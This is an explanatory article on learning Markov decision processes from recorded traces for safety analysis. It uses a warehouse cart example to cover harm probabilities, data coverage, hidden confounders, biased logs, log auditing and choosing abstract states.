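# Learning Markov decision processes from recorded traces

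## Markov decision processes, traces and passive learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system whose behaviour depends partly on choice and partly on chance. At each step, a person or a controller picks an action, and the system moves from its current state to a next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The model goes back to operations research in the 1950s. Researchers now use it in planning, robotics, reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error) and verification (checking whether a system meets its specification).

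Engineers usually write such a model by hand, from a design or documentation. Old software and bought-in components often lack good enough documentation for this, but logs of past runs may still exist. Passive learning means trying to infer the model from those logs alone. Engineers often want the model for safety analysis, to work out how likely the system is to reach an unwanted state and how much that depends on the actions taken.

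### States, actions, labels and traces

For example, a cart carries goods across a warehouse where people walk. It starts in the state "clear", with nobody close. The only action there is "go", which completes the delivery with probability 0.8 and brings the cart near a person with probability 0.2. Near a person, the driver can keep going or slow down. Either action can lead to a collision. If it doesn't, the cart returns to "clear" and has to set off again. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

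| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| clear | go | near 0.2; done 0.8 |
| near | go | collision 0.10; clear 0.90 |
| near | slow | collision 0.02; clear 0.98 |

Formally, an MDP consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a non-empty set of available actions for each state, and a transition probability P(s, a, s′) for each state s, action a available in s, and next state s′. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. Since every state needs an action, "done" and "collision" each get a dummy action that leads back to the same state with probability 1.

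In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues split each transition into a choice of action, to which the model assigns no probability, and then a random draw of the next state. Leaving the choice open is useful when the modeller does not know the environment, the order in which parallel components will act, or some detail of the system itself. It is also useful when a controller will make the choice and the modeller wants to compare controllers.

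The word "Markov" stands for an assumption about memory. Given the current state and the action, the earlier history makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state:

P(next state | whole history, action) = P(next state | current state, action)

For the cart, this means that "go" in "near" leads to a collision with probability 0.10 whether the cart is meeting its first person or its tenth. That could easily be false. If a person who has dodged the cart once watches out for it afterwards, the second encounter is less dangerous than the first, and the four-state model is wrong. The modeller can repair it by using two copies each of "clear" and "near", one for before the first encounter and one for after. Whether the Markov property holds therefore depends on the choice of states, since a state has to contain everything about the past that still affects the future. The problem of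 abstraction is how to group the details of a real system into states that meet, or nearly meet, this requirement.

An observer may see only a state's label, and different states may share a label. In the repaired model, a distance sensor would output "near" both before and after the first encounter, though the risks differ. The observer can still work out the state by checking whether the cart has been near someone before. In a deterministic labelled MDP, the observer can always work out the state from the actions and labels so far, because there is a single starting state, and the current state, the action and the next label together determine the next state. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, build their learning method on this class because every observed sequence leads to exactly one state.

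A trace is a recorded run: the observed states or labels and the actions taken, in order. One trace of the cart is

clear, go, near, slow, clear, go, done.

Papers use the word "trace" differently. Forejt and colleagues use it only for the sequence of actions, while Mao and colleagues learn from sequences of alternating inputs and outputs, as above.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

The probability of that trace depends on both the MDP and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The policy is needed because the table does not show how often the driver slows down. In verification, a policy is usually called a scheduler, and sometimes an adversary or strategy. A policy may choose actions at random, and its choice may depend on the whole history. If the choice depends only on the current state, the policy is memoryless.

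Given a policy, the probability of a trace is the product, over all its steps, of the policy's probability of choosing the action and the probability of the transition that followed. For the trace above, the transition probabilities are 0.2, 0.98 and 0.8, which multiply to about 0.157. The only policy factor that matters is the probability of choosing "slow" in "near". The trace therefore occurs in about 15.7% of runs if the driver always slows down there, and in none if the driver never does.

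No open choices remain at this point, and the result is a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no actions. For a memoryless policy π the chain has the same states as the MDP, and its probability of moving from s to s′ is the average

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

A policy with memory needs a larger chain. Forejt and colleagues give an example of a system that can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, or by a risky one, which succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. Their policy picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and never afterwards, so the chain needs separate states for the first attempt and later ones. In the general construction, the chain's states are whole finite histories of the MDP. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025)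 defines the chain the same way.

Averaging over actions loses information. Suppose the driver tosses a coin in each encounter to decide whether to slow down, and an analyst sees only the sequence of states. From "near", the analyst sees a collision with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. This is correct for that driver, but the probability would also be 0.06 if both actions carried a risk of 0.06, if "go" carried 0.12 and "slow" none, or if the two rows of the table were swapped, so that slowing down was more dangerous. All four carts produce the same chain under this driver, but a driver who slowed down more often would face a different collision risk in each. More data on the states alone would not distinguish them. The analyst needs a record of the actions and an MDP, which keeps separate probabilities for each action.

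Mao and colleagues moved from chains to MDPs for much the same reason. A chain can describe the average behaviour of a system's environment, if one runs enough experiments to measure it, but the guarantees for an open system should hold in every environment it may run in.

### The probability of harm

We mark some states as unsafe. For the cart, the unsafe state is "collision". The harm probability of a policy is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state under that policy. In verification, this is called a reachability probability, and for a Markov chain we can find it by solving a set of linear equations. A variant counts only harm within a stated number of steps.

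Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) sets the method out in a form that suits hand calculation:

- If s is unsafe, x(s) = 1.
- If no path leads from s to an unsafe state, x(s) = 0.
- Otherwise x(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s, s′) · x(s′), the average of x over the possible next states.

The zero rule is needed because the cart stays in "done" for ever. The averaging rule alone would give only x(done) = x(done), which any number satisfies. Once the zeros are filled in from the graph, the remaining equations have exactly one solution.

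Now let the driver always choose "go". The equations for the two states still open are

x(clear) = 0.2 · x(near) + 0.8 · 0

x(near) = 0.10 · 1 + 0.90 · x(clear)

Putting the lower line into the upper one gives x(clear) = 0.02 + 0.18 · x(clear), so

x(clear) = 0.02 / 0.82 = 0.0244, or 2.44%.

On a single round trip from "clear", the cart collides with probability 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 and returns safely to "clear" with probability 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, after which it faces the same risk again. Adding up the rounds gives 0.02 × (1 + 0.18 + 0.18² + …), which is 0.02/0.82 again. A step limit cuts this sum short, so the harm probability is 2.00% within two steps and 2.36% within four.

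If the driver always slows down near people, the same calculation has 0.02 in place of 0.10:

x(clear) = 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98 · x(clear) = 0.004 + 0.196 · x(clear)

x(clear) = 0.004 / 0.804 = 0.00498, or 0.50%.

Slowing down makes each encounter five times safer but reduces total harm by a factor of only 4.9, because a cart that avoids a collision goes back to "clear" and may meet somebody else.

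So the cart has no single harm probability. Lecture slides from TUM, the technical university in Munich, state that such quantities are "not defined per se" for MDPs in general and depend on the policy. One can still define a range without naming a policy. The minimum harm probability is the lowest value that any policy can achieve, and the maximum is the highest (strictly, the infimum and supremum over all policies). The cart's range is 0.50% to 2.44%. Policies that toss coins or remember the past cannot get outside it, because each encounter still carries a collision risk between 0.02 and 0.10, and the harm probability rises with that risk. The coin-tossing driver's harm probability is 0.012/0.812, or 1.48%.

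Whether the minimum or the maximum matters depends on who chooses the actions. If the analyst will design the controller, the minimum is the best that any design can achieve. If someone else will choose the actions, perhaps carelessly, a guarantee has to hold even at the maximum. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a weighted form of this maximum, with several target states at once, as its verification objective.

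### What there is to learn

All of this assumed that the table of probabilities was known. An analyst who has only traces must learn the probabilities from them. If the states are known and the traces show them, the analyst can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. If the traces show only labels, and different states may share a label, the analyst has to learn the states as well. The main approach to this harder task is state merging, which treats two histories as the same state when their recorded futures look alike.

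Passive learning uses only traces that already exist, whereas in active learning the algorithm queries the system while it learns (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025, *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*).

A simpler way to use traces is to count the runs that ended in a collision, without learning a model. Given enough runs with the coin-tossing driver, the proportion would be close to 1.48%. This is an estimate for the behaviour policy, the policy that was acting when the traces were recorded. It is often useful, but it cannot be used to estimate the 2.44% and 0.50% that the other two drivers would produce. An MDP learned from the same traces can give all three figures, provided it has the right states and the traces contain enough of both actions.

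### Where the methods come from

State merging began in grammatical inference, the study of how to recover a grammar or an automaton (a machine with finitely many states) from example strings. Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published the Alergia algorithm in 1994 to learn stochastic regular grammars, which assign a probability to every string. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) followed with a class of algorithms that identify the structure of the smallest stochastic automaton underlying a sample.

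The link to safety came ten years after Alergia, through model checking, which automatically tests a model against a formal requirement. In *Learning continuous time Markov chains from sample executions*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) learned chains in which the time between steps is random too, and expected the method to help verify systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. In a companion paper, *Statistical model checking of black-box probabilistic systems* (2004), they tested requirements directly on recorded runs. They assumed the passive setting, in which an analyst can watch a system already in service but cannot control it.

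Mao, Chen and colleagues at Aalborg University (2011) then adapted Alergia to Markov chains in *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*, without requiring the system to be available for testing. They wanted probabilistic models because a real device may react differently to the same inputs in different surroundings, which breaks methods that require one fixed response to each input sequence. They also proved that, for data from a deterministic labelled chain, the learned model and the true one give the same probability, in the limit of large samples, for any property in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the cart never collides".

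Their 2012 paper added actions, producing IOAlergia, an algorithm that learns deterministic labelled MDPs. Mao and colleagues tested it on simulated slot machines, where they could compare the learned model with the one that had generated the data. By 2016 the group had a single convergence proof covering chains, MDPs and continuous-time chains. IOAlergia is still in use, and von Berg and Aichernig include it in AALpy, an open-source Python library for learning automata.

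The 2012 method of Mao and colleagues requires traces produced by a "fair" scheduler, one that chooses every action infinitely often. They could arrange this in their experiments, but an existing log may fall well short of it. If the warehouse only ever employed drivers who slow down near people, its traces contain nothing about what "go" does near them.

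## What observed traces can and cannot determine

Even an endless log would give only the exact probability of every finite trace under the behaviour policy. If two MDPs, each with its own behaviour policy, give every trace the same probability, no learning method can determine from the log which one produced it. A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the endless log gives it the same value. A harm probability can be unidentifiable for several reasons, and collecting more data of the same kind does not fix any of them.

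### States that no experiment could tell apart

Two states are behaviourally equivalent if, for every policy started in either state, some policy started in the other gives every trace the same probability. In a deterministic labelled MDP, this means that the two states have the same label and that any sequence of actions leads to the same labels with the same probabilities from both.

One version of the cart model has two copies of the state "near", one for before the first encounter and one for after. If people do not become more careful after the first encounter, both copies carry the same risks and lead to the same futures. Even an experimenter with full control of the cart could not tell them apart, so a learner can at best return a single "near". The merged model still gives the same harm probabilities as the original.

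Traces cannot determine the probability of harm if harm has no label of its own. Suppose a cart's log records "stopped" both when the cart hits somebody and when its battery dies, and the cart stays put in either case. The labels then don't distinguish the two states. The traces give the probability of stopping, which is only an upper limit on the probability of a collision.

Two states are equivalent only if they respond the same way to every possible experiment, but a log records only the actions that one behaviour policy chose. Two states that respond very differently to "go" will look the same if the policy never chose "go" in either. An analyst can also merge states that the traces do distinguish, but that is a fault in the choice of states rather than a limit of the data.

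### Actions that nobody took

Cart A is the cart from the earlier table, where "go" in "near" leads to a collision with probability 0.10. Cart B is identical except that this probability is 0.50. Suppose all the drivers always slow down near people. Any trace that contains "near, go" has probability zero for both carts, because the policy factor is zero. Every other trace depends only on table rows that the carts share, so each trace has the same probability for both carts. The harm probability is therefore 0.50% for both. If the drivers switched to "go", it would be 2.44% for cart A and 11.1% for cart B.

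With p for the unknown collision probability, the harm probability of always choosing "go" is

x(clear) = 0.2p / (0.8 + 0.2p),

which runs from 0 at p = 0 to 20% at p = 1. So the log isn't worthless here. It shows that the cart comes near a person on one departure in five, and this caps the harm at 20%. But it gives no reason to prefer any value inside the range.

Software may still print a single number. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) estimates transition probabilities from counts and gives an unseen state and action pair equal probabilities for all next states, only so that the row adds up to 1. For the cart, "go" in "near" would lead to each of the four states with probability 0.25, and the harm probability would be 1/14, or 7.1%. That figure is an artefact of the placeholder probabilities. The paper's own method does not rely on them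 because it also heavily penalises unseen pairs, but anyone who used the estimated table without the penalty would be relying on them.

The opposite mistake is to treat an untried action as an impossible one. In the 2012 definition by Mao and colleagues, the probabilities for an action in a state may add up to 0, which means the action is unavailable. An action with no counts could easily look the same. A model checker would then leave "go" out of the driver's options near people and return a maximum harm probability of 0.50%. Mao and colleagues avoid this by letting the scheduler try every action in every state. If the action is impossible, the system stays where it is and returns an error message, so the data distinguish impossible actions from untried ones. A log from ordinary operation may contain no such messages.

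### How much coverage a policy needs

Actions that drivers took only rarely are a milder form of the same problem. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset, measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it for any policy π as

C(π) = max over s, a of μ_π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a).

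Here μ_π(s, a) is the share of π's decisions that take action a in state s, and μ_D(s, a) is the corresponding share in the data. Many papers give later steps less weight when computing μ_π, but the cart's runs are short, so we can count all steps equally, leaving out the dummy actions at the end.

Under any policy, the cart visits "near" once for every five visits to "clear" on average, so one decision in six falls in "near". If the drivers who produced the log chose "go" in a fraction b of their encounters, the pair "near, go" makes up b/6 of the data, compared with 1/6 of the decisions of a driver who always goes. The coefficient for always choosing "go" is therefore 1/b. It is 2 for a log from the coin-tossing driver, 100 if drivers chose "go" in 1% of encounters, and infinite if they never did.

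This number translates directly into the length of log needed. Chen and colleagues present a method that finds a policy within ε of the best one from about

S · C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

recorded transitions, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, C is the coefficient of the best policy and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The requirement grows in proportion to C. Their theorem concerns finding a good policy rather than estimating a harm probability, but the reason carries over: among N recorded decisions, "near, go" turns up only about bN/6 times. To see it equally often, an analyst needs a log 50 times as long from the 1% drivers as from the coin-tosser.

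Thin coverage can mislead a learner even when the dataset is very large. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a learner chooses between two options with average rewards of 1 and 0. Each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain the good option N − 1 times and the bad one once. A learner who picks the option with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 on average, however large N is, because the single observation of the bad option may happen to be high. Likewise, if the data contain only one "go" near a person and it ended well, the estimated collision risk would be zero.

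If the coefficient is infinite, no log is long enough. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the behaviour policy in this case. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, adds the qualification "without further assumptions", which matters for safety work because an engineer may be able to justify such assumptions. If an engineer can argue from braking distances that "go" is at least as dangerous as "slow", then p is at least 0.02, and that argument alone narrows the range for always choosing "go" from 0–20% to 0.50–20%. Assumptions made for mathematical convenience cannot replace this sort of knowledge. *A Tutorial* (2025) points out that even strong assumptions about the form of the functions to be learned do not make offline learning efficient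 if coverage is poor.

The coverage needed also depends on the question. Evaluating one policy requires data on the state-action pairs it uses. Earlier theory often required a finite bound for all policies at once. Chen and colleagues call this all-policy concentrability and consider it unrealistic for most logs. But it is hard to estimate a maximum harm probability without something close to it, because the maximum is taken over every action in every reachable state, including those that sensible drivers avoid.

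C is defined over single decisions, which is a large part of why a learned model is useful. If an analyst instead looked for whole runs in which the coin-tossing driver chose "go" every time, only one in 1,024 runs with ten encounters would qualify. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares coverage of state-action pairs with coverage of whole trajectories and finds that the gap between the two coefficients can be exponential. A model needs only the smaller coefficient, the one for state-action pairs, because it can combine steps from different runs, though each combination relies on the Markov property.

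### Causes missing from the log

So far, the recorded frequencies have been reliable wherever there were enough observations. They become unreliable if an unobserved confounder, a factor missing from the log, influences both the action and its outcome.

Suppose that the warehouse floor is wet in half of all encounters and dry in the other half, at random each time, and that the log does not record which. On a wet floor, the cart collides with probability 0.20 if the driver keeps going and 0.10 if the driver slows down. On a dry floor, the figures are 0.02 and 0.01. (These replace the earlier collision risks.) Slowing down halves the risk on both floors. The drivers can see the floor, and they slow down in 90% of encounters on wet floors and 10% on dry ones. On average, 2,000 encounters then look like this:

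| Floor | Action | Encounters | Collisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | slow | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| wet | go | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| dry | slow | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| dry | go | 900 | 18 | 2% |

Without the first column, the analyst sees 91 collisions in 1,000 encounters with "slow" and 38 in 1,000 with "go", which makes slowing down look more than twice as dangerous as not slowing down.

The frequencies are correct as descriptions of what happened, but they answer the wrong question. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write down what a learner actually estimates in this situation. With z for the hidden factor, it is

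Σ_z P(z | near, a) · P(collision | near, a, z).

The first factor depends on the drivers' habits. Among encounters with "slow", 90% had a wet floor. A new policy that always slows down will meet wet floors only half the time, so its risk is

Σ_z P(z | near) · P(collision | near, a, z) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 5.5%.

The same calculation for "go" gives 11%. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos give the example of medical records, where doctors choose treatments based partly on unrecorded symptoms. Sicker patients get the stronger treatment, so the treatment looks harmful.

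The error also distorts the estimated probability of harm. A model learned from the log gives 0.94% for always choosing "go" and 2.22% for always slowing down, so an analyst would recommend "go". The true values are 2.68% and 1.36%, so harm in the warehouse would be almost three times as likely as expected and about twice as likely as with always slowing down.

Good coverage does not prevent this problem. Each action appears in half of all encounters, so this log is as well balanced as the coin-tosser's. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports the same problem on a standard simulated task, controlling a one-legged hopping robot. The policy that produced the data had access to the angle of the robot's thigh joint, but the program that learned from the data did not, and adding good-quality data did not help.

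The bias arises only if both links are present. If the drivers could not see the floor, or ignored it, the log would show 11% and 5.5%, which are the right averages for a new driver who also ignores it. If the log recorded the floor, the analyst could make it part of the state, which would remove the bias. The bias also cannot arise in the setting of Mao and colleagues, where the scheduler's choices depend only on the states so far, which the learner can reconstruct. An analyst working with real logs has to check whether this condition holds.

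The log alone cannot determine whether slowing down raises the risk. In a second warehouse, the floor could be irrelevant, drivers could toss a coin to decide whether to slow down, and slowing down could itself carry a risk of 9.1%, against 3.8% otherwise, perhaps because people step out in front of slow carts. Its traces would have exactly the same probabilities as those from the first warehouse. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind by constructing two confounded MDPs with identical data in which the value of a new policy differs by 2εH, on a scale from 0 to H. Here H is the number of steps in a run, and ε determines how strongly the hidden factor influences the behaviour policy. So even with infinite data, one can at best find bounds on the new policy's value.

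The widest bounds come from assuming nothing about the hidden factor. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) calls them "no-information" bounds. The driver slowed down in half of the encounters, and 9.1% of these ended in a collision. For the other half, the outcome of slowing down is unknown, so the risk there could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall risk of "slow" therefore lies between 4.6% and 54.6%.

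To get narrower bounds, Kausik and colleagues limit how far the hidden factor can shift the drivers' choices. The odds of an action are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. Their assumption is that knowing the hidden factor multiplies or divides these odds by at most Γ. If drivers take the action in a share π of encounters, the true risk then lies between α and β times the observed one, where

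α = π + (1 − π)/Γ and β = Γ + π(1 − Γ).

In the warehouse, the odds of "slow" are even overall and 9 to 1 on a wet floor, so the correct value of Γ is 9.

| Assumption | Risk of "slow" | Risk of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| no confounding (Γ = 1) | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Γ = 2 | 6.8–13.7% | 2.9–5.7% |
| Γ = 9 | 5.1–45.5% | 2.1–19.0% |
| none | 4.6–54.6% | 1.9–51.9% |
| true value | 5.5% | 11.0% |

In the row for Γ = 2, the ranges do not overlap, so an analyst who thought 2 was a cautious choice would wrongly conclude that slowing down is more dangerous. The ranges begin to overlap at a Γ of about 2.4. An analyst cannot determine Γ from the log and has to get it from somebody who knows what drivers look at. I would therefore put more weight on the value of Γ at which a conclusion no longer holds than on bounds computed from a guessed Γ.

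The problem is worse when the hidden factor depends on its own past values, for instance because the floor stays wet for a whole shift. Kausik and colleagues prove that a standard evaluation method can then be wrong by an amount proportional to the length of the run, even with infinite data, adequate coverage and a behaviour policy that ignores the hidden factor. A factor that stays fixed throughout each run is easier to handle, because one can group runs that behave alike and estimate each group separately.

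Extra information can also restore an exact answer. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, use an instrumental variable, which influences the action but affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose management had ordered everybody to slow down on randomly chosen days, and 5.5% of encounters on those days ended in a collision, against 6.45% on ordinary days. Encounters where drivers would have slowed down anyway contribute 0.5 × 9.1% = 4.55 percentage points on both kinds of day. The remaining 0.95 points on the days of the order must come from the half of encounters where drivers would otherwise have kept going. Slowing down in those encounters therefore carries a risk of 1.9%, half the 3.8% recorded for "go". This comparison gives the true benefit of slowing down without any record of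 the floor. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxy variables, which are recorded quantities that carry enough information about the hidden one. Both approaches require further assumptions that the analyst has to defend. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the causal effect as generally not identifiable without such assumptions or auxiliary information.

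### How the runs came to be recorded

Learning theorems, including the convergence results for state merging, also depend on assumptions about how the data was collected. Besides a scheduler that keeps choosing every action, Mao and colleagues assume that the runs are independent, that each begins in the known starting state, and that the length of a recording doesn't depend on what happens in it. They also require that recordings have no maximum length, so that the data can include states far from the start.

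Runs are not independent if one affects the next. For example, drivers may be more careful for a week after a collision, so that week's runs are not independent draws from the same process. A thousand such runs may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. If the change is permanent, the log contains runs from two different systems.

The learner cannot reconstruct the state without knowing the starting state. If a recording starts in the middle of a shift with the label "near", nobody can tell whether the person ahead has met the cart before. If the two states labeled "near" have different risks, the learner can't assign the outcome to either.

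Of these conditions, safety logs are most likely to break the one on length, because recording often stops when something goes wrong. Mao and colleagues want recording to continue after a failure, so that the failure label repeats. They allow it to stop there only if the failure has its own label and the system can never leave it, as with the cart's "collision" state, because the rest of the run is then certain.

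If a cart can recover from a light bump and drive on, a log that ends at every bump contains nothing about what happens afterwards. A collision may also cut the power before the recorder writes the outcome. The trace then ends with the state "near" and the action "go", and an analyst who counts only complete transitions discards the collision. If the outcome is lost in half of all collisions, a true collision risk of 10% is estimated as 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If it is lost in all of them, the estimate is zero.

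Whole runs can be missing too. An insurer may take the files of every serious collision, or a company may keep all collision files and delete most of the others to save space. With drivers who always choose "go", one run in 41 (2.44%) ends in a collision. Losing half of the collision runs lowers the recorded proportion to 1.2%. Keeping every collision run but only a tenth of the others raises it to 20%.

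If all runs that end in an accident are missing, this also biases the estimates for steps at which nothing went wrong. The remaining runs show the cart coming near a person on 18% of departures instead of 20%, because runs with more encounters were more likely to end in an accident. An analyst who corrected the collision risk by hand would still have a biased model.

If the analyst knows what fraction of each kind of run survived, they can correct the estimate by weighting each surviving run by one over that fraction. If a tenth of the harmless runs survived, each survivor counts ten times, and the 20% accident rate falls to 2.44%. This fails when the fraction is zero, because no runs of that kind are left to weight. It also fails when the fraction is unknown, because a log with 20% accidents could equally be a complete record of a much more dangerous cart.

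### Auditing a log

Most of these faults cannot be detected from the traces, so auditors also have to question the people who ran the system and kept the records.

- **The question.** Write down the policy whose harm probability you want, and list every state and action pair it can use. For a maximum over all policies, list every pair.
- **The label for harm.** Check that each kind of harm has its own label, and that no harmless event shares it.
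- **Counts.** Count how often each listed pair occurs. Where the count is zero, give a range for the harm probability, as with the 0–20% above. Where coverage is poor, Steier recommends interval estimates in place of attempts to improve the policy, and no deployment until more data are available.
- **Missing actions.** Find out whether an action that never occurs was impossible, forbidden or merely unpopular.
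- **What the operators knew.** List everything that could have influenced their choices and compare it with the recorded fields. An automatic controller whose inputs are all in the log rules out confounding, provided nobody could override it. For human operators, work out how large Γ would have to be to reverse your conclusion, and ask them whether that is plausible.
- **Differences between operators.** Compare outcomes for the same state and action across people with different habits. If "slow" looks much safer for drivers who slow down everywhere than for those who do it rarely, suspect a hidden factor.
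- **Starts.** Confirm that each recording begins in the same known state, and set aside those that begin midway.
- **Endings.** Find out why each recording stopped. Count the runs that end in an action without an outcome, and look at which states they end in.
- **Missing runs.** Compare the number of runs with an independent source such as dispatch records, and the number of accidents with the accident book. Ask who can delete files, and on what grounds.
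- **Changes over time.** Mark the dates of repairs, software updates, new rules and serious accidents, and check whether the frequencies shift at those dates.

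## Choosing the abstract states

The cart's four states were given in advance, but a real log contains raw measurements. Ten times a second, it might record the cart's position and speed, the distance to the nearest person, the battery voltage and the reading of a contact sensor. The same combination of values rarely occurs twice, so an analyst who treated every combination as a state would see most states only once, which is too few visits to estimate transition probabilities.

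*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) studies a water treatment plant whose logs contain 25 sensor readings and 26 software variables, most of them decimal numbers. Two existing learning algorithms could not produce any model from simulated logs of the plant without grouping the records. An abstraction solves this problem by mapping each raw record, or each history of records, to one of a manageable number of states.

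### Predicates from the safety requirement

A predicate is a yes/no question about a raw record, such as "is a person within three metres?". With k predicates, each record becomes a string of k answers, so there are at most 2^k abstract states. Wang and colleagues take their first predicates from the safety requirement, because the probability of harm cannot be computed from a model that has no state for harm. The cart must not touch anybody, so its first predicate is "is the cart touching anybody?".

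That predicate alone gives a useless model. It has only two states, "contact" and "no contact", and "no contact" covers both carts on the move and carts that have finished their delivery. If the log contains any collisions, the model has some small probability of moving from "no contact" to "contact" at every step. Nothing else can end a run, so the harm probability is 1. Wang and colleagues got this result in all their test cases when they used only the predicate from the requirement, although the true probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.64.

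A second predicate, "delivered?", separates the finished carts. The model still has a single state for "clear" and "near", so it misestimates the risk of "go". Of every 11 "go" decisions in a log from the coin-tossing driver, 10 are made in "clear" and one in "near". On average, the 10 lead to 8 deliveries and the one leads to 0.1 collisions. For a driver who always goes, the model therefore gives a harm probability of 0.1/8.1, or 1.2%, about half the true 2.44%. A third predicate, "person within three metres?", fixes this by separating "clear" from "near". Three predicates allow eight combinations, but only the four familiar ones occur.

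Only the first of these predicates came from the requirement. Someone who knows the system has to add the others by asking how a run can end safely and what changes the risk of an action.

### Requirements that need memory

Suppose the requirement is that the cart must stop within three steps of coming near a person. No single record can show whether the cart has broken this rule, so the state needs a countdown:

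- When the cart comes near a person, the countdown starts at 3.
- Each step that ends with the cart still moving near the person lowers it by 1.
- If the cart stops or the person leaves, the countdown switches off.
- If it reaches 0, the cart enters an unsafe state called "too late" and the model keeps it there.

The analyst can compute the countdown from an old trace, even though nobody recorded it. The probability of breaking the rule is now the probability of ever reaching "too late", so the usual equations apply. The same construction works for any limit K, replacing "near" with K states.

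These extra states need not require more data. The countdown is only part of the model and doesn't affect how people or brakes behave. If "near" was a good state without the countdown, the analyst can estimate its probabilities once, from all visits, and copy them to every value of the countdown. But if a cart that has braked for two steps is more likely to stop than one that has just started braking, "near" was not a good state and should include speed.

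The system's behavior may also depend on past events. If people grow more careful after a first encounter, the state needs a predicate for whether the cart has met somebody before.

### When grouping is exact

A grouping is exact if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group have the same probability of moving to each group, for every action. In symbols, for every action a and every group G,

Σ_{s′ in G} P(s₁, a, s′) = Σ_{s′ in G} P(s₂, a, s′).

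The two states must also offer the same actions and agree on whether they are unsafe. Computer scientists call this stochastic bisimulation.

The condition compares the probabilities of reaching groups, not individual states. Suppose the warehouse has two aisles, each with its own "clear" and "near" states. "Go" from "clear" in aisle 1 can lead to "near" in aisle 1 but never to "near" in aisle 2. The two "clear" states can still form one group if "go" leads from each to a "near" state with probability 0.2 and the two "near" states carry the same risks. If the probability were 0.3 in aisle 2, the grouping would not be exact.

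Exact grouping preserves the harm probability of every policy that chooses by group. Solving the equations for the grouped model gives each group a value of x, which can be copied to all its members. Each original equation averages x over the possible next states. Since x is the same throughout a group, only the total probability of reaching each group matters, and that is the same for all members of the current state's group. The copied values therefore satisfy the original equations, which have only one solution once the zeros are filled in. The minimum and maximum over all policies are preserved too, because basing choices on details finer than the group cannot lower the minimum or raise the maximum.

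### Approximate grouping

Exact grouping is rarely available. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that it doesn't reduce the number of states in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. In *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) use a looser condition, which lets the two sides of the equation above differ by at most a tolerance η for every action and every group G. If the model has rewards, those may differ by up to a separate tolerance.

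The tolerance η applies to every pair of states in a group. If three states have collision risks of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 and η is 0.02, each neighbouring pair qualifies, but the three cannot form one group because the first and last differ by 0.04. A procedure that keeps adding states similar to the last one added can therefore produce a group whose states differ by much more than η.

We can also group states by what they imply for decisions. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five kinds of exact abstraction. The paper uses rewards, so we can apply it to harm by giving harm a penalty of 1. The best policy is then the one with the lowest probability of harm.

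| Kind | What the members of a group agree on | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| model | the probability of moving to each group, for every action | the harm probability of every policy that chooses by group, and the steps leading to harm |
| Q^π | the harm probability after each action, whatever policy follows | the harm probabilities, but not the steps |
| Q* | the harm probability after each action, if the best policy follows | the minimum harm probability, and how much one wrong action adds |
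| a* | the best action, and the harm probability after it | the minimum harm probability, and a policy that achieves it |
| π* | the best action | the best action only |

Each row allows coarser groups than the one above it. Planning in the grouped model finds a best policy for the first four kinds, but can fail for π*, even though the states in each group share a best action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes the list as covering every abstraction proposed up to then.

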